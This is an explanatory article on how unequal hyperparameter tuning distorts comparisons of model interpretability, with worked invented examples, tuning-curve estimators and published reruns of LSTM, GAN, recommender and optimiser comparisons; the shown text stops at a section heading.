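# Unequal hyperparameter tuning in comparisons of model interpretability

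## What is being tuned when two models are compared for interpretability?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms that a person can follow. Researchers often report that one architecture, training method or analysis tool gives more understandable results than another. Each comparison rests on scores that depend on settings the researchers chose. If they searched harder for good settings on one side, that side may score higher because of the extra search. Unequal tuning has distorted accuracy rankings in machine learning many times. It can also distort interpretability comparisons, which involve more settings.

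*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) compares the interpretability of two small language models, which predict the next word of a text. Both are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and were trained on TinyStories, a corpus of short children's stories. In each main layer of the sparse model, at most 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active at a time. The dense model has 1,024 neurons in each of these layers and no limit on how many are active. Korznikov et al. tested how well a short verbal description of a neuron predicts when it is active. The dense model scored 0.605 and the sparse model 0.866, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

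The authors made many choices by hand before they measured either model's interpretability. They trained 28 sparse models and 7 dense ones, combining seven layer widths with four sparsity limits and a setting with no limit. All 35 ran for 300,000 steps with the same batch size and the same schedule for the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustment that training makes at each step. From the sparse models, the authors picked the sparsest one with an acceptably small share of dead neurons, meaning neurons that practically never fire. They compared it with the dense model that had the same validation loss, a measure of error in predicting unseen text. For the test, they chose a language model to write the descriptions (GPT-4o-mini), the passages it would see, the number of neurons to sample (100) and the number of held-out passages for each neuron (20).

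The size of the sparse model's lead depends on which dense model it is compared with. A dense model of the same width scored 0.667 and the narrowest dense model scored 0.565, so the lead ranges from 0.20 to 0.30. A comparison that uses a single learning rate schedule cannot show how much the lead would shrink if someone searched for dense settings that favour interpretability.

### The vocabulary of tuning

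A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses rather than one learned from the data in training, such as the learning rate or the number of neurons allowed to be active. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. Researchers usually choose among configurations by scoring each on a validation set, which is data held back from training. They make the final measurement on separate held-back data, the test set, because the best of many validation scores tends to overstate how well that configuration performs.

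This search is called tuning, and the tuning budget is the effort put into one side of a comparison, measured in configurations tried, compute or researcher time. Even when the budgets are equal, one side may start from better values, be searched over a more suitable range or be tuned for a different goal. The term "tuning asymmetry" covers all of these differences.

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. Nobody expects one seed to be better than another in general, but changing the seed changes the result. Korznikov and colleagues used one seed for all 35 models, so their confidence intervals (0.82 to 0.91 for the sparse model, 0.55 to 0.65 for the dense one) cannot include the variation between training runs, which can decide a close comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*,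 Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one interpretability tool from three seeds each. On nine of the benchmark scores, a different variant scored best with each seed.

A confound is a factor that differs between the two sides of a comparison along with the factor under study and also affects the outcome, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant odd habits in language models, such as a preference for Italian food, and measured how easily interpretability tools could uncover them. How often a model showed its habit was a confound, because a more frequent habit is easier to uncover whatever method produced it. They therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until nearly all the variants showed the habit at a similar rate, within six percentage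 points of a reference model. The tools still did far better on some variants than on others. Tuning removed a confound in this study, but it introduces one when one side of a comparison is tuned more than the other.

### Four measures of interpretability

The first commonly used measure is circuit size. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is enough to reproduce a given behaviour when researchers ablate the rest. Ablating a component means replacing its activation (its output) with zero, its average or some other value to see what depends on it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 small Python coding tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that keeps the task loss at 0.15, then counted its edges, the nonzero weights that connect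 its parts. Fixing the loss matters because a circuit can always be made smaller if it is allowed to get worse at the task. By this measure, their models with mostly zero weights have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of comparable dense models.

A person may not be able to understand a circuit even if it is small, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy". Size also misses much of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes rather than only reproducing its output. Gao and colleagues held the discarded components at their average values. If those components were irrelevant, any value from their normal range should work as well, but in early experiments the researchers found that requirement much harder to meet.

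Another measure applies to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. From an activation vector x the SAE computes feature values h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and then a reconstruction x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises

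‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity. The hyperparameter λ sets the weight of the penalty, so an SAE with a low λ will usually reconstruct better and use more features. A fair comparison measures reconstruction at the same number of active features, preferably over a range of such numbers.

The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not measure whether features are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature at a time could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and offer no insight, since its dictionary could list every activation. Sparsity also encourages a defect called feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may fail to activate on an arbitrary few of them because more specific features activate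 instead.

The figures of 0.866 and 0.605 come from the automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages in which a neuron or SAE feature fires and writes a description of that neuron or feature. A language model then uses only the description to predict which of a set of new passages will make it fire. In the simplest version, the score is the share of correct predictions. Scoring takes little enough compute to cover thousands of features, but it considers only when a feature fires, not what the feature does to the model's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and checked whether those with higher scores were also better for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. The rank correlation was about 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It fell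 to about zero when they steered only with the features that had the largest effect on the model's next-word predictions.

Disentanglement scores measure whether separate concepts sit in separate features, so that a researcher can change one concept without changing the others. In the RAVEL test, the researcher swaps feature values to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checks whether it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. Another test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, ablates the features most relevant to one category and compares the damage to that category with the damage to others. These tests cover only the concepts their designers included. They also have their own settings, such as the number of features to ablate. Chanin found that, with 500 features ablated, the Targeted Probe Perturbation score fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would rank an untrained SAE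 above a trained one.

### Where tuning enters

Tuning happens at three stages of an interpretability comparison. Researchers first train the models they will compare. In the extraction stage, they fit a tool to each model, such as an SAE or a pruning method that isolates circuits. In the scoring stage, they score the extracted object using particular prompts, thresholds and ablation rules.

Using the same setting for both models can favor one of them during training. Korznikov and colleagues gave sparse and dense models the same learning rate schedule, but the best learning rate may differ between them. Gao and colleagues found that models with fewer nonzero weights need larger learning rates, and they searched over learning rates in every experiment. Their finding concerns sparsity in weights, not in active neurons, so it does not transfer directly to the *Sparse Transformer* models, but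 it does show that a shared learning rate can favor one model over another. The grid of 35 models also has four sparse configurations for every dense one. This imbalance probably did less harm than it could have, because Korznikov and colleagues chose their sparse model by its sparsity and dead neurons, not by its interpretability score.

Some comparisons need an extraction stage on only one side. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) compares a model that has a built-in dictionary of features with a dense model plus an SAE fitted afterwards. A badly tuned SAE would lower the dense side's score even though the dense model had not changed. When both sides need extraction, the amount of search matters a great deal. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning attempts for each combination of model and task, and report that results were generally poor in the first rounds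 and improved dramatically towards the end. If one side had received only the first few rounds, its circuits would have looked larger than they are.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, express this dependence as a formula. A circuit is C = A(Ŝ, Λ), where Ŝ is the estimated importance of each component, Λ is the hyperparameters, and A is the procedure that uses both to select the circuit's components. The model affects the circuit only through this estimate, Ŝ. When they varied several parts of the pipeline at once for a single task in the small language model GPT-2, they got many different circuits from the same network.

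*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied four things at the scoring stage of automated interpretability: the body of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. Together these accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE's architecture did, for all four scores and both language models tested. In one case, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7%. Much of this instability is in the scores of individual features, and averages can be steadier. In the smaller language model, the average of the score most like the one in *Sparse Transformer* ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four bodies of text. That spread of 0.033 is much smaller than a lead of 0.26, but larger than a lead of 0.02 between two SAEs would be.

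A scoring rule can also favour one model even when it is applied identically to both. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scores improved significantly when the describing model saw examples from the whole range of a feature's activity and not just the strongest ones. Korznikov and colleagues showed it only the strongest. This plausibly lowers the score of a dense neuron that responds to several unrelated things more than that of a sparse neuron that responds to one. If so, the scoring rule accounts for part of the gap. Cut-offs raise a similar problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) counts a weight as interpretable if its score reaches 0.75, and the ratio between sparse and dense models could be quite different at 0.6 or 0.9.

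### Why accuracy comparisons are less exposed

To compare accuracy, researchers train two models and count correct answers on the same test set. Most of the tuning happens in training. An interpretability comparison adds two stages, extraction and scoring, and a weakness in either looks like a property of the model in the results.

Accuracy also gives both sides the same target, since researchers tune for the same quantity they report. Interpretability has no agreed target. The "true features" of a language model are unknown, as Chanin notes, so researchers tune for something else, usually loss or reconstruction, and measure interpretability afterwards. Improving one can worsen the other. Gao and colleagues found that training on more text improved their models' loss but generally made the circuits larger, so tuning a model hard for loss may make it look less interpretable. The choice of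 measure can also reverse a ranking. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE design called Matryoshka did slightly worse than its rivals on reconstruction but clearly better on disentanglement. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) makes a related point about models that rank genes by importance. Configurations with equal accuracy can yield different explanations, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them.

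The interpretability tool, too, has often been developed on one of the models being compared. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine image classifiers, partly by feature visualisation, which synthesises images that activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Earlier researchers had tuned its settings mainly on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Zimmermann and colleagues retuned the two most important settings for each model, the number of optimisation steps and the strength of a term that keeps the images varied, but could not revisit every design choice. In a second version of the experiment, participants saw real images from the training data, which require none of these settings, and the newer models were still no more interpretable than GoogLeNet. The finding that scale does not improve interpretability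 therefore does not depend on the visualisation tool, although GoogLeNet's strong results with synthetic images might.

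## How does unequal tuning produce a false winner?

Small invented examples show how far unequal tuning can separate the scores of two models that are in fact equally interpretable.

### More configurations

In the first invented example, the interpretability scores of models A and B follow the same distribution across the configurations a researcher might try. It is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The researcher tries n configurations of A and m of B, then reports the best score on each side. Every one of the n + m configurations is equally likely to have the highest score, so A wins with probability

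n / (n + m)

With 20 configurations against 1, A wins 20 times in 21, or about 95% of the time. The formula holds for any continuous distribution, as long as both models' scores are drawn independently from it.

The size of the lead depends on the shape of the score distribution. For normally distributed scores, *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) gives the expected best of n scores as the mean plus c(n) standard deviations, where c(n) is 1.163 for 5 configurations, 1.539 for 10 and about 1.87 for 20. A's expected best of 20 is therefore 0.60 + 0.05 × 1.87, or about 0.693, while B's single configuration scores 0.60 on average.

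| Configurations of A (invented example) | Expected best score | Chance of beating one configuration of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.658 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.677 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.693 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.725 | 99% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few configurations. Going from 10 configurations to 20 raises the expected best score by only 0.016, yet a side with twice as many configurations as the other still wins two times in three. An imbalance between two long searches can therefore decide a close ranking but rarely explains a wide gap. *Sparse Transformer* has a grid of 28 sparse and 7 dense models. If all 35 scores had come from one distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, and Korznikov and colleagues had picked the best score on each side, the sparse side would have won 80% of the time, by about 0.03 on average. They reported a lead of 0.26.

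Real searches can level off faster than the normal curve implies. Bajgar and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model 197 times with random hyperparameters. The expected accuracy of the selected model rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five, but only to 63.5% with twenty.

### Better settings and lucky seeds

A configuration can win a search because its settings are better or because its random seed was lucky. Better settings will benefit anyone who uses them, but the part of the gain that came from a lucky seed disappears when someone reruns the configuration on fresh seeds. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, where whoever picks the highest of several noisy measurements also picks favourable noise.

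To separate the effect of better settings from luck in the invented example, suppose that differences between settings contribute a standard deviation of 0.04 and seeds contribute 0.03. The combined standard deviation is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05, as before. On average, the real share of the winner's gain equals the settings' share of the variance, which is 0.0016/0.0025, or 64%. Of the 0.093 that A gained from trying 20 configurations, about 0.06 therefore comes from better settings and 0.03 from luck. On fresh seeds, A's winning configuration would score about 0.66 and still beat B's 0.60, because rerunning removes the luck but not the advantage of the extra search. The best of 20 configurations of B would also score about 0.66 when rerun.

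Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula. The measured score of the best of K candidates exceeds its true value by (1 − h²) × σ × c(K), where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. They studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. The noise in these scores comes mainly from having few test questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

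Reporting only the best of several random seeds inflates scores in a similar way. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, across 2,047 tabular datasets. Reporting the best of 10 seeds raised AUC by 0.045 on average, but the inflation disappeared once a dataset had 5,000 rows. Interpretability scores are often based on much smaller samples, such as the 100 neurons per model in *Sparse Transformer*.

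Luck also matters more as a search closes in on good settings. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained control programs for robots and games from recorded data. In 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, scores varied more between configurations than between random seeds. But among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so choosing among good settings depends heavily on luck.

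A test set removes some of this luck, but its scores become biased too once researchers use it to choose between models, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. Bajgar and colleagues extend their formula to the test score of a model chosen on validation data. The expected test score is the mean plus ρ × σ × c(n), where σ is now the standard deviation of test scores and ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores. When only the seed varied, ρ was 0.10 for one model and 0.18 for another, so picking a lucky seed gained almost nothing on the test set. When the hyperparameters of one of these models varied too, ρ rose to 0.83, because better settings carried over to new data.

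Rerunning finalists can reverse a ranking. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares two ways of searching for reward functions, which tell a learning program what to aim for. An evolutionary search found a candidate that scored 0.707 on three seeds per task, against 0.610 for the best from random search. On ten fresh seeds per task, all three evolutionary finalists scored lower than before, and the best of them scored 0.596, against 0.632 for the best from random search. The winner's curse could explain that drop, but not why all three random-search finalists scored higher. The reruns used different seeds for the two groups, which may account for part of the reversal.

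### A shared setting

Giving both models the same single configuration equalises the number of tries, but it can still produce a false winner. For another invented example, let x be a setting on a logarithmic scale, such as the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate. Suppose that the number of edges in a model's circuit follows

log₂(edges) = 6 + 0.5(x − x*)²

where x* is the model's best setting, 0 for A and 2 for B. At its own best setting, each model has a circuit of 2⁶ = 64 edges. If the researcher trains both at x = 0, A still has 64 edges but B has 2⁸ = 256, so A looks four times better. At x = 1 the models tie at about 91 edges, and at x = 2 B looks four times better.

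Subtracting one equation from the other gives the false gap at any shared setting:

log₂(B's edges / A's edges) = 2 − 2x

The gap keeps growing as x moves away from both optima. At x = −2, B's circuit is 64 times as large as A's, though neither model is well tuned. Running more seeds at the same x only measures the false gap more precisely.

In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) provide some support for the quadratic form. They trained 1,024 configurations in each of three tasks. Near the best settings, scores were close to a quadratic function of the hyperparameters plus normally distributed seed noise. This region covered between 34% and 57% of the configurations. However, they measured losses and error rates, and circuit size may follow a different curve.

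*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) defines the untuned gap as the difference between two methods at a shared configuration, and the tuned gap as the difference when each is at its own best configuration. It defines survival as the tuned gap divided by the untuned gap. In the invented example at x = 0, the untuned gap is 2 on the logarithmic scale and the tuned gap is 0, so survival is 0.

Xin compared two versions of weight decay, a training technique that shrinks a model's weights a little at each step, and found a survival of about 7%. The best settings for the two versions differed only by a factor of 1.4, but the shared setting was about four times too high for one and five times too high for the other. A small difference between the best settings produces a large gap when the shared setting is far from both. Survival is unreliable when the shared setting happens to make the two methods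 nearly tie, because the untuned gap is then close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value.

### Unequal ranges, starting values and goals

Researchers who tune both models can still search one of them over the wrong range. In the circuit example, a search from x = −1 to x = 1 can find A's best circuit of 64 edges, but no number of trials in that range will get B below 91. If the best value found is at the edge of the range, the range may be too narrow. Omi and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often their top 10% of configurations lay near an edge with how often the full set did, and found almost no difference for most algorithms.

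A range can also be too wide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of A's range gives good circuits but only a tenth of B's does. If the researcher tries five random configurations for each, at least one will be good 97% of the time for A and 41% of the time for B. Lourie, Cho and He (2023) point out in *Show Your Work with Confidence* that any model tunes faster if its search space is small enough. Trying the same number of configurations for each is therefore fair only if the ranges are fair too.

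Starting values often result from earlier tuning that nobody counts. In *PyHopper*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) ask how much effort should go into tuning a new method when the good range for its established rival is already known. Suppose earlier researchers tried 100 configurations of model A on the same task and published the best one as the default. A new study keeps that default and tries 10 more configurations of A and 10 of its rival, B. The study would report equal budgets, even though 110 configurations of A have been tried and only 10 of B. If the models are equally good, A wins 92% of the time. Inherited defaults can also hurt a model when they come from a different dataset or an older architecture and its rival has just been tuned by hand for months.

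Even systems given the same stated budget may apply it differently. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three systems that choose and tune models automatically, all with the same nominal time budget. The budget was a hard limit for two of them, but it controlled only the search loop of the third, so that system's actual running time could exceed the budget.

The goal of the search matters as much as its size. In the example with a mean score of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, suppose both models get 20 configurations, but the researcher picks A's configuration by its interpretability score and B's by its loss. If low loss and high interpretability have a correlation of 0.3 across B's configurations, the formula with ρ gives B an expected score of 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.093, or about 0.628, against 0.693 for A. If the correlation is −0.3, B's expected score is about 0.572,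 worse than with no tuning. A negative correlation is plausible for some settings, such as the length of training in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots the best score a researcher can expect after n configurations against n. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to estimate the curve from a single random search without training any more models. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n scores are at most v. Random search draws configurations independently, so

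P(best of n ≤ v) = P(one score ≤ v)ⁿ

The probability on the right is unknown, but the share of observed scores at or below v estimates it. Sort the N observed scores from lowest, v₁, to highest, v_N. The share at or below vᵢ is i/N, so the estimated probability that vᵢ is the best of n is (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ. The expected best is the average of the scores with these probabilities as weights:

E[best of n] ≈ Σᵢ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ]

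For example, with four invented scores of 0.50, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.70, the weights for n = 1 are equal and the estimate is the mean, 0.60. For n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 0.64. For a measure such as circuit size, where smaller is better, the same method works with the order reversed.

The left end of the curve shows how well a random configuration does. A steep rise followed by a plateau means the model is easy to tune within that range, and a curve still rising at its right end means more search would probably help. An unequal comparison takes the height of one curve at, say, n = 20 and of the other at n = 1. Plotting both curves lets a reader compare them at the same n. Each curve depends on the search range as well as the model, and this estimate cannot go beyond the N configurations tried. The estimate also does not apply to searches that use earlier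 results to choose each configuration, because those scores are not independent.

When performance is plotted against tuning budget, the curves for two models can cross, so which model is better depends on the budget. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression (a simple linear method) and a convolutional neural network on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets up to about 10 configurations, and the neural network did for larger ones. A laboratory that tried 5 configurations of each model and another that tried 50 could therefore reach opposite rankings without either making a mistake. In another test, Dodge and colleagues used training time as the budget and compared three ways of representing words. One was best below two hours, another between about six hours and a day, and the third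 at around ten days. If the curves for two models' interpretability cross, a claim that one is more interpretable has to include the budget.

The ranking of several methods can keep changing after their scores have nearly leveled off, because small late gains can still reorder them. In Omi and colleagues' robot-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 of about 200 configurations, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

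### Corrections and confidence bands

The 2019 estimate is too low on average. Its formula amounts to drawing n scores from the observed N with replacement, so the same score can come up twice and the highest may not come up at all. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved this bias and gave an unbiased version that draws without replacement. The unbiased version weights vᵢ by C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the four invented scores and n = 2, it gives 0.653 instead of 0.640. The bias can change a conclusion. In a simulation with 25 configurations per model, the original estimate on average ranked a simple neural network above a recurrent one for n from 20 to 25, although the recurrent network was better.

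Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, found that removing the bias makes the estimate vary more from one search to another. When they repeatedly drew 15 to 30 results from 100 real runs of two models, the unbiased estimator ranked the worse model first more often than the other estimators did. In this test, n equaled the number of results drawn, so the unbiased estimate was the highest observed score, which depends on a single run. They recommend the original estimator, which had the smallest mean squared error.

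Neither estimate includes a measure of its uncertainty. Researchers usually measure this with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and records how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap works badly for a maximum, because the resamples can never contain a score higher than the highest one observed. Tang and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

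Lourie and colleagues (2023) built the first valid confidence bands for tuning curves. They start with a band for the distribution of a single score, raise its limits to the nth power, and read off the median of the best of n scores. A 95% band made this way contains the entire true median curve 95% of the time. They also showed why bands are needed. In one sample of 25 configurations per model, the recurrent network overtook the simple one after 13 or 20 configurations, depending on the estimator. In another sample of the same size, it never did. The bands for both samples were too wide to show whether the recurrent network overtakes the simple one.

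Such bands need a lot of data. At 80% confidence, they take about 6.25 configurations for each point of the curve, so bounding the first 20 points takes 125 training runs. Lourie and colleagues (2025) narrowed the bands by assuming the quadratic shape near the optimum. With 48 configurations, the older bands became uninformative after the 8th point, while the new ones extended past the 48th. The fit also distinguishes luck from real gain by estimating seed noise separately from the average score of the best settings. These advantages depend on the quadratic shape, so researchers would need to check that an interpretability score has it before relying on them.

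### Hiding a real difference

The same mechanisms can hide a true advantage. Suppose A's scores average 0.63 and B's average 0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a researcher tries one configuration of A and two of B, their best scores will be nearly tied on average, at 0.630 and 0.628. With three configurations of B, its expected best score rises to 0.642, above A's. Even with one configuration each, A loses about a third of the time by chance.

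A shared setting can also hide a real difference between models. In the circuit example, the best settings are still x = 2 for B and x = 0 for A, but now B's best circuit would have 16 edges and A's would have 64. If both models have 64 edges at x = 0, comparing them there misses B's fourfold advantage. A null result from a shared setting is therefore no more reliable than a positive one.

The direction of an asymmetry therefore matters as well as its size. If a model tried in one configuration beats the best of 20 configurations of its rival, the extra search favoured the rival and cannot explain the win. If both models had the same score distribution, the first would win only one time in 21. This reasoning requires knowing which model the asymmetry favoured. A count of configurations shows which model was searched more, but not which one a shared setting or an inherited default happened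 to suit.

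## Which published rankings changed when the baselines were tuned?

Since 2017, researchers in several fields have rerun published comparisons with more equal tuning. They scored prediction error, image quality, recommendations or training speed, not interpretability. These are comparatively simple to score, so the reruns show fairly clearly how much of a published lead came from tuning.

### Recurrent networks and image generators

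For years the standard network for predicting text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. By 2017 two newer designs had beaten it in published results: the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, an RHN with 24 million parameters had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 65.4, compared with 69.0 for an LSTM with 28 million.

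In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave all three designs the same number of parameters and the same automatic tuner, which used earlier results to choose each new configuration. The tuner searched over six or seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, weight decay and several kinds of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training). It ran about 1,500 trials for one four-layer LSTM. At 24 million parameters, the LSTM, the oldest design, came first with a perplexity of 58.3 (lower is better), followed by NAS at 59.7 and the RHN at 62.2. Retraining the best configurations from new seeds moved perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable.

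Tuning lowered the RHN's perplexity by about 3 points from its published value and the LSTM's by more than 10. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the RHN's creators had already tuned it heavily while developing it, though they could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. The LSTM's lead was wider on Wikitext-2, a larger corpus, where it scored 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the RHN. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on that corpus with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst designs. On a third dataset, which requires predicting single characters, the larger LSTM and RHN tied. Training there lasted only about a tenth as long as in the original RHN work, so the tie is weak evidence of how either design performs at its best.

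A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images by training one network to generate them and another to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN variants with different loss functions on four image datasets. They tried 100 random configurations of each variant on each dataset, then retrained the best one from 50 seeds. Repeating the study would take about 6.85 years on a single GPU. They scored the variants by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values better.

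With enough search, most variants reached similar scores, and a weaker variant with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, one of the two original versions. Their own results leave more of a ranking than that suggests:

| Variant | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
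|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

The Wasserstein GAN had the lower average FID on all four datasets, although its lead on MNIST was much smaller than the variation between seeds. The version with a gradient penalty did much better on faces and much worse on digits, and both gaps were several times the variation between seeds. With equal tuning, the results therefore no longer supported a single best variant, but large differences remained on particular datasets.

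### Weak baselines

Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same class close together. Papers on it had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of these comparisons changed more than the method. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50, while the competing methods used the weaker GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already matched 48.7% of bird photographs to another of the same species, against 41.1% for GoogLeNet. The code for a 2019 paper included a trick that raised accuracy on the bird photographs by 2 points, which the paper did not mention. Most papers also had no validation set, so researchers tuned on the test set.

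Musgrave and colleagues reran the comparison using the same network and the same way of varying the training images for every method, and searched automatically over each loss function's own hyperparameters. They chose configurations by cross-validation, which averages scores over several splits of the training data. Most methods then performed about equally well. But Musgrave and colleagues also fixed the main network's learning rate at 10⁻⁶ for every method, which may partly explain the similar results.

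In recommender systems, which suggest products or articles to users, the baselines were often much simpler than the new methods. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce seven. It compared these seven with simple techniques, such as recommending what similar users liked, and tried 35 configurations of each technique. Six of the neural methods often lost to at least one simple technique. The seventh clearly beat the simple techniques but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

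Many of the margins were small. One of the seven was the Collaborative Memory Network, a neural network whose original paper doesn't report how its rivals were tuned. In a test on scientific articles, its top five recommendations included the held-out article 80.7% of the time, against 82.1% for the similar-users method and 82.3% for a method based on random walks. On product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everyone scored 54.3%, against 42.0% for the neural network. Recommending popular items involves no hyperparameters, so this result reflects a missing baseline rather than poor tuning. The neural network still beat every personalised baseline on this dataset.

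The rerun also treated the simple and neural methods differently. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods themselves but kept the neural methods at the settings the methods' creators had reported as best. Those settings came from earlier searches on the same datasets, so the neural methods had been tuned too, but nobody can say which group was tuned more in total.

### Optimisers that include one another

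An optimiser is the rule that turns each training step's gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, into a change in the model's weights. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, moves the weights a little way against the gradient. Momentum moves them along a running average of past gradients. Adam also divides that average by a measure of the gradient's typical size, separately for each weight:

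θ ← θ − α m / (√v + ε)

Here θ is a weight, α the learning rate, m the running average of its gradient and v the running average of its squared gradient. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and researchers usually leave it at 10⁻⁸. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is nearly constant and the step becomes −(α/ε)m, which is momentum with a learning rate of α/ε. Adam therefore includes momentum as a special case, so fully tuned Adam cannot do worse than fully tuned momentum.

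Two well-known comparisons had found Adam worse than other optimisers. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, reproduced part of each and then tuned more hyperparameters. In an image-classification test from a 2017 comparison, they got the published result, with Adam behind, when they tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned ε and the momentum setting, all four optimisers reached nearly the same error. In a test from a 2019 comparison, Adam trailed momentum when they tuned only the learning rate, but beat it when they tuned every setting.

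The search range mattered more here than the number of trials. Choi and colleagues allowed 10, 50 or 100 trials depending on the task, but in many cases fewer than 20 would have given similar results once the range was right. Across four tasks, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude. They gave each optimiser its own range and checked that the best values did not lie at the edges. They chose the ranges through preliminary runs and experience, and they say this effort is hard to quantify.

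Some differences between optimisers remained after tuning. On a transformer language model, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach a target error, and it matched gradient descent's final result in a quarter as many steps. On a small image classifier, the choice of optimiser made little difference. The inclusion argument also gives an easy way to check other comparisons, because a method that scores below one of its own special cases has not been tuned enough.

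### Claims of faster language-model training

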